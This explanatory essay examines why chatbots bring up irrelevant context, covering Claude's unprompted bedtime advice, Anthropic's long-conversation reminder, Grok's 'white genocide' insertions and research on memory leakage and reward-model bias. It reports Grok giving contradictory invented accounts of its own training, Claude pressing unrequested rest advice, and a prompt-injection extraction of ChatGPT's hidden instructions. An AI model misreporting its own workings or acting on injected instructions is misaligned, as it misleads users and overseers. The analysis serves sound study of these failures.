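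Both personalized groups were also less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon puts people off. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no earlier chats to draw on, only instructions to personalize. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that those instructions may have caused the difference.

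## Chatbots that raised bedtime, hidden reminders and politics unprompted

A researcher running an experiment knows exactly which sentence or stored fact went into the prompt, but users of a deployed chatbot see only an odd remark and have to guess its cause. In three well-known incidents, Claude told people in the morning to go to bed, long chats with Claude turned into discussions of a hidden reminder, and xAI's chatbot Grok followed an answer about television with a paragraph on South African politics. All three look like reactions to irrelevant text in the context, although there was probably no such text in the bedtime case.

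### Bedtime at half past eight in the morning

By May 2026, hundreds of Reddit users had complained that Claude kept telling them to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes several of the messages. Some just said "get some rest", while one user got "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" At about 8:30 a.m., Claude often told another user to sleep and promised to pick up the work "in the morning". Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026) mentions a case at 10:47 a.m. and reports that Claude also told people to drink water and take breaks.

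According to PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026), the behaviour went back to at least March and affected models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. None of these reports shows how often Claude got the time wrong, because people are more likely to post about a "good night" at breakfast than about one at midnight.

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" on X and said the company hoped to fix it "in future models". He did not explain the cause. But Anthropic often edits the system prompts of models already in use, so a plan to wait for future models suggests that the company thought the cause lay in training.

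### The date without the hour

If the product gave Claude the time, the bedtime advice could have been an unneeded mention of it, like remarking that it is late after answering a multiplication question. The system prompt of 16 April, included in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), was in use during the complaints. That prompt contains the field {{currentDateTime}}, whose name suggests both a date and a time.

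*System Prompt* (alespignaNT, 2026) reproduces the prompt that the software gave the previous model, Opus 4.6, including the line "The current date is Friday, February 06, 2026." The line gives the day and date but not the hour, so it would have been the same at 8:30 in the morning and at 11:30 at night. The copy comes from a user and covers only one of the affected models, but nothing suggests that Anthropic added the hour for Opus 4.7.

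Claude might also have looked up the time with a tool, though a model that had just looked up the user's local time would be unlikely to say good night at 8:30 a.m. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions, so Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked Claude to list its tools. The 23 names include a weather service and a recipe display but no clock. Claude might still have found the time with a tool that runs commands on a computer, which could return that computer's time, or with one that searches for tools not on the list.

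Sometimes the conversation itself contains a hint. A user may mention being tired, or paste in an error log with times in it. Otherwise Claude was guessing the hour, so there was no stated time for it to repeat. Law's experiment, in which every timed prompt gave an hour, tests a different situation. (A clock would correct the guess, though Claude might still give unwanted advice late at night.)

### Why Claude and not other chatbots?

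Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power by sending people away. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers this unlikely, partly because Anthropic had recently agreed to a large deal for more computing capacity. The deal came after the first complaints, so it doesn't rule out an earlier motive. Glitchwire raises the same suspicion, but also reports that Anthropic doubled its five-hour usage limits for Pro and Max subscribers and stopped slowing them down at peak hours, which counts against the idea that it wanted to discourage use.

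Other users thought the advice was a deliberate wellbeing feature. Quiroz-Gutierrez also rejects this, arguing that Claude has no information about a person's usage. That argument is weaker, because a model can tell from its context that the current conversation is long. McAllister's promise of a fix is better evidence that Anthropic didn't intend the behaviour.

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude was probably repeating phrases from its training data, having "read 25,000 books on humans' need [for] sleep". This may explain where the phrases come from, but other companies' models were presumably trained on similar books. The developer post *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained* calls Claude the only major model that interrupts debugging to suggest going to bed. If that is right, the cause must be something more specific to Claude.

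Claude's later training is a plausible cause. To handle sensitive conversations, Anthropic says it rewards the model for suitable answers, using people's feedback and the company's own ideas about Claude's character. A model rewarded for showing concern to people in distress might learn to show it more generally, including to a programmer who is merely busy. ChatGPT had a comparable problem when it kept bringing up goblins. PCWorld reports that OpenAI traced this to instructions for a "nerdy" personality that had leaked into the training of later models. That case shows that training can produce such a habit, but it is not evidence of what happened at Anthropic.

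Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested two other causes to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one of which was a hidden instruction in the system prompt. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 tells Claude to maintain "care for the person's mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", but it has no instruction about sleep, rest or breaks. Noqta, citing McAllister, links the bedtime advice to a wellbeing instruction, but the posts that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes don't mention one.

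The wellbeing section is also an incomplete explanation, because Anthropic was already using much of the same wording in October 2025, about five months before March, the earliest month that PCWorld gives for the behaviour. A newer model could have reacted differently to the old wording, but then the change in the model would be part of the cause. The April prompt also has a new rule that Claude should not ask users to stay when they are ready to leave, but that rule was added too late to have started the behaviour.

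Derikiants also suggested that Claude wraps up with a "good night" when its context is nearly full. Willison says the next model, Opus 4.8, still has a limit of a million tokens, enough for several long novels. The apps may impose a lower limit, but Noqta says the advice appears even after a brief afternoon coding session, which should not come close to filling the context.

The length of a conversation could still matter well short of the limit. In ordinary text, long conversations often end with somebody going to bed, so a model may associate the two. Glitchwire notes that users saw the advice after long coding and research sessions. Once Claude has written "go to sleep", contextual entrainment would make another such message more likely. This might explain why Claude repeated the advice, as in "THIRD time tonight", but not why it gave the advice in the first place.

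Later training therefore seems the most likely cause, perhaps with long conversations setting off the habit. No published test has confirmed this.

### How to find the cause

A good test would start with saved conversations in which Claude gave bedtime advice. The researcher would delete the advice and everything after it, then have the model write the answer again many times, changing one thing at a time.

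| Change to the saved conversation | What a large drop in bedtime advice would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remove the wellbeing section of the system prompt | The section contributes to the advice |
| Remove any reminder that Anthropic added | The reminder contributes |
| Remove earlier turns but keep the last question | Length, or something in those turns, contributes |
| State that it is 9 a.m. | The model was guessing a later hour |
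| Use an older Claude model with the same text | A difference between the models contributes |

If the advice continued after the researcher removed the whole system prompt, the reminders and any talk of tiredness, that would be strong evidence that training caused it. The researcher could run this test through Anthropic's API, where developers write their own system prompts. Anthropic notes that updates to its apps' system prompts don't apply there.

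Developers disagree about whether the advice appears there. The post on the "go to sleep" bug reports it in both the API and Claude Code, while others describe it as a feature of the chat apps. Small trials can easily produce this kind of disagreement. If the advice appears in a share $p$ of comparable conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2%, a developer who tries 20 conversations has only a 33% chance of seeing the advice, and would need about 150 to raise the chance to 95%. A few conversations without the advice therefore don't show that the API is free of the problem.

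In spring 2026, Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude Code had become worse at programming, and at first even Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its tests or its staff's use. It eventually identified several separate changes, including an edit to the system prompt that it reversed on 20 April. Engineers can easily test an edit like this by undoing it and comparing the results. If the bedtime habit came from training, there may be no single edit to undo, and only Anthropic could search the training data and rewards for the source.

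It is unclear whether newer models still give unprompted bedtime advice. None of the complaints described here involves a model later than Opus 4.7, and the latest is from the last week of May 2026. The behaviour may have stopped, or it may no longer have been news. Anthropic's published prompts don't show which. The Opus 4.7 prompt of 9 November still has no rule against bedtime advice, so the company apparently did not try to suppress it in that prompt, although it has used prompts to discourage other habits, such as overusing "genuinely".

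The September prompt for Fable 5.1 tells Claude to assume the user is "a capable adult" and to avoid claims about anyone's mental state. Anthropic doesn't connect either instruction with sleep, but both would discourage telling users they must be exhausted.

### A reminder inside the user's message

Products send reminders because models tend to lose track of early instructions in long conversations. Pydantic, which makes tools for software developers, calls this "instruction fade" in its documentation and recommends repeating important instructions at the end of the request. Anthropic's apps add a reminder called the long_conversation_reminder to the end of the user's message, where the model reads it just before answering.

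The reminder became controversial for its content as well as its position. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, quotes its instructions to Claude to skip flattery, examine the user's theories critically and watch for signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality. Fitzgerald objects that users could see this text in Claude's thinking logs, the reasoning that the app displays before an answer, and felt the product was treating them as unstable. The article also quotes a user whose recent long conversations had all turned into "a meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are".

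Fitzgerald's article is a polemic, and this one quotation doesn't show who started the discussions. In Fitzgerald's account, the user reads the reminder in the log, loses trust and then brings it up. By then the reminder is relevant, and Claude is answering a question about it. The complaint would be an example of an unneeded mention only if Claude had brought up the reminder in an answer before the user did. A thinking log is a borderline case because the model writes it and the user can read it, but it isn't part of the answer.

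A chat model is likely to mention some added information unprompted, because it learns in fine-tuning to respond to what is in the user's turn. It identifies that turn mainly by special markers at its beginning and end, so text that software adds between them looks like something the user typed. Vectara, which sells tools for building AI agents, warns in its documentation that, to the model, "it looks like the user said it". In Vectara's example, a user asks, "how do I deploy?" and the software adds a note that the user is on the enterprise tier, with a rule about quoting discounts.

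Someone who received that message from a colleague would naturally respond to both parts. Claude's system prompt tries to prevent this misunderstanding by explaining who adds the reminder, and the explanation has changed over time:

| Published prompt | Purpose of the reminder | Warning about imitations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations" | None |
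| April 2026, Opus 4.7 | To help Claude "remember its instructions" | Users can add tagged text that claims to come from Anthropic, so Claude should be cautious |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | To help Claude "keep its instructions" | Almost the same as in April |

All these versions tell Claude to follow the reminder only if it is relevant and otherwise to continue normally. None tells Claude to leave the reminder out of its answer or explains that the user may not know it exists. The warning about imitations is useful for security, but it might also encourage comments, because a model that has to decide whether a passage really comes from Anthropic may discuss it in its reasoning, which users might see.

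Placing reminders outside the user's turn should make it clearer that the user didn't write them. Opus 4.8 accepts system messages in the middle of a conversation, as Willison noted when it came out, so developers no longer have to put reminders in the user's turn. But the published prompts for Fable 5.1 in September and Opus 4.7 in November still describe the reminder as added to the user's message.

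As another safeguard, Pydantic's software sends the reminder with the current request but doesn't save it in the conversation history, so old copies don't pile up. Each saved copy would give the model another chance to mention the reminder and would look like another message from the user.

A researcher could test the effect of position by putting the same reminder in the user's turn in one set of conversations and in a system message in another. The users should never refer to it themselves. If Claude mentioned the reminder mostly when it was in the user's turn, the reminder's position would be the cause. If Claude mentioned it about equally often in both places, the content would be the more likely cause. If Claude hardly ever mentioned it in either place, users probably started most of the discussions in the complaints.

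Fitzgerald proposes keeping safety measures out of sight. Hiding the reminder would stop users from reading it, but the reminder could still change Claude's tone, even when it had no bearing on the conversation. A user who found Claude suddenly colder would then have no clue why.

### Could the reminder have caused the bedtime advice?

The reminder could plausibly have prompted the bedtime remarks, because it appears in long conversations and mentions wellbeing. Users' copies of it repeat the system prompt's request that Claude make sure the person "is approaching things in a healthy way", which a model might apply to someone who has been working for hours. The timing also partly fits. Codependent AI, a blog about relationships with chatbots, reported in spring 2026 that many people had begun to get the reminders again, around the time of the bedtime complaints.

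But the text that users quoted doesn't mention sleep, and much of it pushes Claude away from the affectionate tone that the bedtime messages often had. Fitzgerald complained that the reminder made Claude distant and critical. It is also unclear whether the wording was the same in spring 2026, since Anthropic publishes a description of the reminder but not its text. A brief coding session should not have triggered the reminder by length alone, although Anthropic may also send reminders when a classifier, a program that sorts messages by type, flags something.

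Users could collect some evidence themselves by comparing how often bedtime advice follows a reminder visible in the thinking log with how often it appears in similarly long chats without a visible reminder. This would be only suggestive, because the log may not show every reminder. Anthropic could settle whether the reminder causes the advice by leaving it out of a random half of long conversations and counting how often Claude mentions sleep in each half.

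### Grok and "white genocide"

The incident with the best-documented cause began on 14 May 2025 and lasted a few hours. Grok added comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on X, the social network. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Fortune (2025) reported that when another user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name, Grok correctly answered twice since 2020, then began a new paragraph about farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid chant.

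NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) calls the claims of genocide false. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, had previously accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, the company explained that the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that whoever did it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, and that xAI reversed the modification.

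The timing supports this explanation. The unrelated comments appeared on the day of the edit, and Grok had stopped making them by the next day. We would expect this sudden start and stop if software added an instruction to every request and then removed it. xAI's admission is also fairly credible because it was embarrassing, though the company chose the word "unauthorized", which shifts the blame to an unnamed person.

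An instruction in a system prompt affects a model more than a date does, because models learn in fine-tuning to follow instructions, while a date is information they can leave unused. If the instruction doesn't make clear when it applies, the model has to work that out for each question. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR after a later Grok scandal that such models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

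xAI's description suggests that the instruction was about one political topic and that Grok applied it too widely. There is another possibility. Zeynep Tufekci, a professor at Princeton, got Grok to produce what it presented as the exact wording of its instructions. As Futurism reported, this text told Grok to accept the genocide narrative as real and to reflect that view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". If those words are genuine, Grok did not misjudge the scope of the instruction. It applied the instruction to unrelated questions because the instruction told it to.

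The alleged text partly matches the replies. It mentions farm attacks and the chant, and includes an instruction to acknowledge "complexity", and Grok called the truth "complex" in its reply about HBO. But in that reply Grok also said that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and it expressed scepticism about "both narratives", which conflicts with the alleged instruction to accept the genocide claim as real. Grok might have followed one part of the instruction and ignored another, or the text might be wrong.

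Grok could have made up the text, perhaps from public speculation about the cause. In a separate conversation shown by Futurism, it cited users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so it evidently had access to some of what people were writing about the incident. When other users asked why it kept raising the subject, some of its replies attributed this to an instruction from xAI. A day later, in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025), Grok's explanation was a fine-tuning update that had supposedly given the topic too much weight. The explanation was technically detailed but contradicted xAI's statement.

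Grok has no record of its training to consult, and there is no reason to think it retained the removed instruction. Its explanations are therefore weak evidence unless someone can check them independently. The date GPT-5 gave Willison was more useful because he could compare it with a calendar.

The original text of the modification would settle most of this. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI later posted Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, but publishing later prompts doesn't reveal the deleted instruction. With the original, researchers could run the same version of Grok on unrelated questions such as the one about HBO, with several versions of the instruction:

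| Instruction about South Africa | What it would mean if Grok still raised the topic |
|---|---|
| None | Something other than the prompt change contributes |
| Applies only to questions about South Africa | Grok applies the instruction too widely |
| Gives no limit on when to apply it | The instruction is ambiguous, and Grok reads it broadly |
| Applies "even if the query is unrelated" | Grok follows the instruction as written |

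Counting the replies affected that day is harder because Grok's posts on the subject soon began to disappear from X. The examples that remain in news reports are the strangest ones, and they don't show how many unrelated questions Grok answered normally while the instruction was in place.

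## Telling or training a model to ignore what does not matter

The simplest remedy for unneeded mentions is to leave the information in the context and add a sentence telling the model when to use it. ChatGPT has apparently done this since July 2023, when OpenAI introduced custom instructions, which let users write a note about themselves for the model to read in every chat. On launch day, the developer swyx got the model to output the text around the note, and Willison quoted that text in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. The undated OpenAI forum post *Memory don't work !* gives a longer extract. Both texts come from users rather than OpenAI, but they match almost word for word where they overlap.

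According to the longer extract, the model sees the user's profile in all conversations, and "this means it is not relevant to 99% of requests". The model should "quietly think about" how closely the request relates to the profile, on a four-step scale, and acknowledge the profile only if the request is "directly related" to it. Otherwise it should not acknowledge that the profile or the instructions exist. The word "quietly", which surprised Willison, is presumably meant to stop the model from writing its verdict in the answer, which would itself be an unneeded mention. But the rule limits only what the model acknowledges, so the profile can still change an answer as long as the answer doesn't mention it.

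Claude Fable 5.1's prompt has a similar clause, which tells the model to mention its knowledge cutoff only when relevant. But in the same passage, Anthropic also says that wherever its knowledge could be superseded, Claude "says so and directs the person to ...". Almost any fact about a company or a price could be superseded, so the passage both discourages and encourages such remarks. The passage also has a rule that Claude "does not use a name the person has not given", even one it could infer from an email address. This rule is easier to apply because the model has to check only whether the user gave the name, not whether the name is relevant.

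A relevance clause requires the model to make a new judgment for every message, and when the information is seldom relevant, even a small error rate can make most mentions of it unneeded. Suppose the profile matters in 1% of requests, as the ChatGPT extract implies, and the model wrongly judges it relevant in 5% of the others. Over 100 requests, the model would mention the profile about five times without need and at most once with good reason, even though it judged 95% of the irrelevant cases correctly. Real error rates can be much higher, as Feng and colleagues found with GPT-5.

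The clause also leaves the unwanted subject in the context, where contextual entrainment can make the model more likely to use its words. If the clause names the subject, it adds another mention.

### Naming what the model must not say

People who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots of the time had a similar problem. The system prompt told a model to avoid one subject and discuss an alternative, such as one of Nike and Adidas but not the other. The model then had to continue a conversation likely to lead to the forbidden subject.

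OpenHermes-7B, a small downloadable model, mentioned the forbidden subject in 36% of its answers when instructed not to, and in 33% without the instruction. This rise is only slightly larger than the margin of error, but the instruction clearly didn't help. It lowered the rate from 33% to 25% for a Llama 2 model and from 33% to 13% for GPT-4. The OpenHermes models sometimes answered a question about the forbidden subject, then apologised and said they weren't allowed to discuss it. In these cases the user had asked about the subject directly, which makes the test harder than leaving the date out of an answer to a multiplication problem.

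Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why such bans fail, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The 2,500 prompts each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured the probability $P_0$ that the model would give this word, then added an instruction not to use it and collected 16 answers to each prompt. The share of answers that broke the ban roughly followed

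$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

The formula gives 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have used and 45% for one it was certain to use.

A model is normally unlikely to mention an irrelevant date or the user's dog, so the prompts with a low $P_0$ matter most here. For 1,004 prompts, $P_0$ was below 20%. In 942 of them, the model's most likely answer left out the forbidden word, and the ban had lowered the word's probability by 2 percentage points on average. In the other 62, the most likely answer contained the word, and the ban had raised its probability by 41 points. These effects roughly cancel out over all 1,004 prompts, so the ban did no good on average. For words with a $P_0$ of 80% or more, it lowered the probability by about 56 points.

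These figures come from one small model and one-word answers. Rana also excluded prompts that already contained the forbidden word. A product that injects the date already has it in the context before any rule mentions it, so naming it again may do less harm. Rana suggests forbidding a category, such as all cities, instead of a word, but did not test this. The ChatGPT extract similarly refers to "the profile" rather than its contents.

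A ban in the system prompt may also weaken as the conversation grows, because the whole conversation comes after it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden concept became more accessible to models immediately after the instruction, and more so when long or related text followed.

More capable models can literally obey an instruction not to mention a subject and still reveal it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the stories it wrote for Holtzman and West.

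### PersistBench: facts from another part of life

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models ignore stored facts in the system prompt. Each of 200 questions came with 4 to 16 facts about the user, some from a different area of life than the question. The researchers called it cross-domain leakage when one of those facts inappropriately influenced the answer.

In one example, a user asks for deep-sea documentaries, and the stored facts include a fear of deep water after nearly drowning. Models warned the user about the phobia. In another, a friend has told the user, "I just need some space to figure things out." A former partner used the same words when ending the relationship, and models treated the friend's words as if they were just as final.

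A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence. Each model answered every question three times, and a question counted as failed if any answer scored 3 or worse. The median leakage rate by this measure was 53%. The table also gives the rate for a single answer, which is closer to what a user would experience. It includes results for 100 other questions on which a stored fact should have helped.

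| Model | Leakage in a single answer | Leakage in any of three answers | Failure to use helpful facts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 13.0% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0% | 40.0% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 5% |

GPT-4o leaked little but also made poor use of facts it needed. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, so a model doesn't have to give up useful personalization to avoid most leakage.

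A search program looked for combinations of facts and questions that made models fail, so the leakage rates don't show how often models fail on ordinary questions. A control experiment on 50 of the questions is a better guide. Pulipaka and colleagues replaced each user's facts with facts from other samples, and the failure rates fell to between 2% and 20%, depending on the model. Facts that share a word or theme with the question are evidently much harder for models to ignore than facts picked at random.

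### Stricter instructions and sorted facts

Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote several instructions for using the stored facts. A permissive one encouraged the model to personalize every answer. A restrictive one began "Default: ignore all memories" and let the model use a fact only when a correct answer required it. A third told the model to check whether each fact was relevant and whether the question was about the user or someone else. They generated another with an optimization program that revised the instruction based on failed answers.

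In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried the same instructions on seven models in August 2026 and also changed the layout of the facts. Products commonly insert stored facts as a plain list. The researchers instead had a model sort the list under eleven headings, such as health, employment and finance. In the version that worked best, the model could add up to two headings of its own. The facts and the model that answered stayed the same.

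These are the average failure rates across the seven models. The beliefs column comes from 200 additional questions that called for a neutral answer even though the user had strong views on the subject.

| Layout and instruction | Leakage | Siding with stored beliefs | Failure to use helpful facts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, standard | 56% | 97% | 23% |
| Plain list, permissive | 74% | 99% | 19% |
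| Plain list, restrictive | 28% | 85% | 32% |
| Plain list, relevance test | 43% | 91% | 22% |
| Plain list, optimized | 56% | 92% | 19% |
| Sorted, standard | 47% | 95% | 21% |
| Sorted, restrictive | 25% | 85% | 31% |

Sorting reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points, or about 16% of the original rate. The abstract describes the reduction as 8.8% "relative to the baseline", but the results for single models show that the figure is in percentage points. For DeepSeek V3.2, for example, leakage fell from 69% to 55%. Failures to use helpful facts also fell, from 23.3% to 20.7%. That difference is only about 18 of 700 answers and could be chance, but there is no sign that sorting made the models less useful.

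The restrictive instruction removed far more leakage, but its side effects depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage fell from 64% to 4%, but the rate at which it failed to use helpful facts rose from zero to 47%. With the relevance test, its leakage fell to 34% and it still made full use of every helpful fact. The optimized instruction left average leakage unchanged, although Pulipaka and colleagues had found it to be one of the best compromises. Their result depended largely on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which was among the seven models. A developer who changes models would therefore have to test the wording again.

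One example shows how sorting the stored facts can help. A marketing strategist asks for a plan to launch a high-speed delivery service that will "collide" with competitors' market share. The stored facts include that the user's sister died in a high-speed collision with a truck. When the facts were in a plain list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote a section on safety and called it "especially resonant given your personal connection to road safety". When they were sorted, with the death under "social" and the job under "employment", it wrote a plan that didn't refer to the sister.

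Hannoon and colleagues think that headings let the model focus on the relevant group. Another of their examples fits this explanation. The sorting model filed a friend's stroke under the user's own health, and the answering model then leaked it. But they didn't test the same headings with facts sorted under them at random. The questions came from a search for prompts that made models fail with a plain list, so any change of layout might have lowered the failure rate somewhat.

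Sorting the facts is cheap because a product needs to do it only once for each user and then file new facts as they arrive. Preparing the facts for all 500 questions, including a more elaborate version with subheadings, cost between $0.35 and $6.11, depending on the model.

### Influence that remains without a mention

The plan that mentioned the user's connection to road safety also recommended "safety-first logistics" as a selling point and offered the slogan "Fast. Safe. Always." The plan from the sorted facts had neither. With only one answer of each kind, we can't tell whether the sister's death caused the difference. If it did, telling the model not to mention her would have removed one tactless phrase but left a marketing strategy built around her death.

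The questions about beliefs come closer to measuring this kind of influence. In one, a famous interior designer asks what to think of a junior colleague's proposal to use stain-resistant fabric in a family room. According to the stored facts, the designer would never compromise aesthetics for practicality, and models played down the proposal. The restrictive instruction forbade any reference to stored beliefs and halved leakage, but models' answers still favored those beliefs on 85% of the questions, down from 97% without it. Sorting the facts made even less difference.

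These rates are too high to take literally. The grading model, which could see the stored beliefs, failed about 30% of the answers even when the answering model had received no facts. Some of the beliefs also seem relevant. In one example, a lead engineer who considers daily meetings a waste of time asks what to put in a proposal for the team's daily workflow. The engineer could reasonably want a plan without such meetings.

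Even so, the pattern matches Wang and colleagues' finding that models told to check whether they needed personal information mentioned it less but still narrowed their suggestions. A model told not to mention something can check for it as it writes, but it has no comparable way to check how its answer would have read without the profile.

### Training and the reward for showing memory

Training could make a model better at following such instructions. Castricato and colleagues had a model write conversations that ended with a mention of a forbidden subject, then rewrite the last answer without it. They trained the OpenHermes models to prefer the rewritten answer. With the ban in the prompt, the rate of mentions fell from 36% to 17% for the smaller model and from 34% to 15% for the larger. Without the ban, the rate stayed at about 34%, so the models had learned to follow the instruction, not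 just to avoid certain subjects. Training on problems with distractors also helped a small model with arithmetic.

Training can also have the opposite effect, through the reward model. This is a program that scores answers and so stands in for human judges while a company trains its chatbot. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, of which somebody has marked the better one. If $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ are the scores of answers $a$ and $b$, the usual assumption is

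$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

The company trains the reward model to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones, then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives extra points to answers that mention something from the user's profile, because this seems attentive, the chatbot will learn to mention such things whether or not they help.

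*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) provides evidence of this bias. 87 people supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, along with facts about themselves and recent events in their lives. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with nine of these facts and once with none, and the person chose the better answer. The model's instructions called for one of three degrees of personalization. The conservative version allowed a fact only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary one asked for facts where relevant, and the aggressive one encouraged them wherever possible.

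| Degree of personalization | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Ordinary | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Aggressive | 35% | 49% | 16% |

People liked personalization less the more of it there was, and even the conservative version had almost no advantage over no memory. With ordinary instructions, people preferred GPT-5.2's and Claude's answers with memory, but preferred Gemini's without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. The study used only the 15 questions per person where memory changed the answer most, so the percentages don't apply to everyday questions, many of which memory would hardly affect.

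Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than people did. Among the 291 pairs on which people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model called Skywork chose it 81% of the time when the stored facts were included in its input. Without those facts, Skywork chose the answer without memory more often, so its preference for memory seems to come from matching details in the answer to the stored facts. Training a chatbot on these scores would teach it to mention what is stored about the user, though the study doesn't show that any company has done this.

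To correct the bias, the researchers built a reward model that rates each pair on about a dozen features, using weights learned from people's choices. It predicted the preferred answer in 72.8% of the clear cases, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a direct judge and 55% for always choosing the answer without memory. Part of this gain may come from differences between the three chatbots, since always picking the kind of answer people more often preferred for each chatbot would have been right about 64% of the time.

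The two features with the most weight were the number of headings and the length of the answer, which have nothing to do with memory. Relevant memories counted in favour of the personalized answer, and unwarranted assumptions about the user counted against it. The model was right 62.5% of the time when it used only the features related to memory.

An advantage of this method over a rule about mentions is that people compared answers written with and without their stored facts, so their choices could also reflect facts that changed an answer without being mentioned in it. But the researchers have not yet trained a chatbot with their reward model, so its effect on unneeded mentions, silent influence and useful personalization is unknown.

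### Rewriting the prompt before answering

In 2023, Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar of Meta proposed System 2 Attention, named after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. A language model first rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant parts, then, in a separate step, answers from the rewritten version alone. Weston and Sukhbaatar reported improvements on questions containing a misleading opinion and on arithmetic problems containing irrelevant sentences.

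The answering model never reads what the first step deletes, so it can't mention that information or be silently influenced by it. No instruction or layout can guarantee this. However, the model doing the first step still reads the original information, which can distract it while it decides what to delete. If it deletes a fact that the answer needs, the second step can't get it back.

Rewriting the prompt also takes time, because a model generates one token at a time. If 500 tokens of a 5,000-token prompt are worth keeping, the model has to read the whole prompt and write those 500 tokens before it can start on the answer. That delay may be acceptable for a long report, but it is a lot of extra work to keep the time of day out of a short answer such as "408".

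Pulipaka and colleagues tested a related method that needs less computation, in which a small OpenAI model selected the stored facts that the main model would see. Average leakage fell from 50% to 31%, but failures to use helpful facts rose from 19% to 27%, a drawback similar to that of OP-Bench's filters. The selection hardly changed how often models sided with stored beliefs, probably because a belief about interior design looks relevant to a question about a sofa. A model still has to judge which facts are relevant, whether the main model ignores the others or another model removes them first.

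## Supplying context on request instead of every time

Instructions, training and filters all have to deal with information that is already in the context. A product can instead leave the information out and give the model an on-demand tool for getting it, a function such as a clock or a search of past chats. At first the context contains only the tool's name and a short description. The model can call the tool by writing a request in a set format instead of an answer. The product's software then runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again to write the answer.

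A model that has to call a clock tool can't repeat the time or be influenced by it until it makes the call. But to decide whether to call the tool, it still has to judge whether the time is relevant. Failing to check the clock may produce an answer that ignores something important, whereas misjudging the relevance of a timestamp in the prompt usually produces only an odd remark.

### A clock or a timestamp

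In May 2026, while users were complaining about Claude's bedtime advice, Daniel Jeong compared the two designs in *Claude doesn't know what time it is*. Claude either told Jeong it had no clock or guessed the time, often wrongly. Other users found that Claude's phone app could call a clock but its website couldn't. Jeong inferred from the chatbots' behavior that Gemini's app put the time into its instructions on every turn and that ChatGPT worked it out from the user's internet address, but was unsure about Gemini.

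Jeong argues that a timestamp is simple and always available. However, every prompt then carries it, and a detail that changes with each message might also change how the model behaves. A clock tool keeps the timestamp out of the prompt, but the model "has to know to call it", and Jeong expects that the model often won't call it when time matters only implicitly.

"What time is it?" clearly requires a clock. Jeong's harder examples are drafting a reply to an email and pacing a negotiation, where the right answer at 9 a.m. may be wrong at 11 p.m. A user who asks for a draft without mentioning the time gives the model no prompt to check it. The model might then write that a document will arrive "this afternoon" in an email the user sends just before midnight. Jeong doesn't count missed tool calls, so "often" is an impression, though a test with coding agents found many.

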